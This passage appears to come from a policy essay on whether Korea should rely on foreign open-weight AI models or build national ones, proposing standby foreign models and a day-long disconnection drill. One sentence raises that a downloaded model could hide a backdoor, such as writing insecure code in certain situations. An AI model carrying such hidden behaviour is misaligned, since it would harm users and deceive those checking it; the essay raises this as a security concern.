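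### Are open-weight models enough?

The cheapest alternative would be to download the best open-weight models, whatever their origin, and run them on machines in Korea. That would provide most of the same continuity and let the state spend far less on training. Naver's decision to build on Nemotron suggests that even a company able to train its own model may find this sensible. Korea could also keep copies of models from American, Chinese and European developers, so that it didn't rely on any one of them.

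Advocates of national models can answer that if foreign developers all stopped publishing, Korea's copies of their models would become increasingly outdated. A foreign model would also be hard to check for hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code in certain situations, because downloading the weights doesn't reveal what the developer trained it on.

These are good reasons to keep one or two teams in Korea that can train models, but they don't justify insisting on Korean models for at least 80% of a public chatbot. Foreign developers are unlikely to all stop publishing models at once.

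The two approaches also work well together. Each operator could keep a few tested foreign open-weight models ready on Korean machines, to use if its main models failed or fell too far behind. The ministry could then ask operators to run for a day disconnected from foreign cloud services and closed models. This would expose overlooked dependencies on foreign companies, such as in a search tool, payment system or safety filter.
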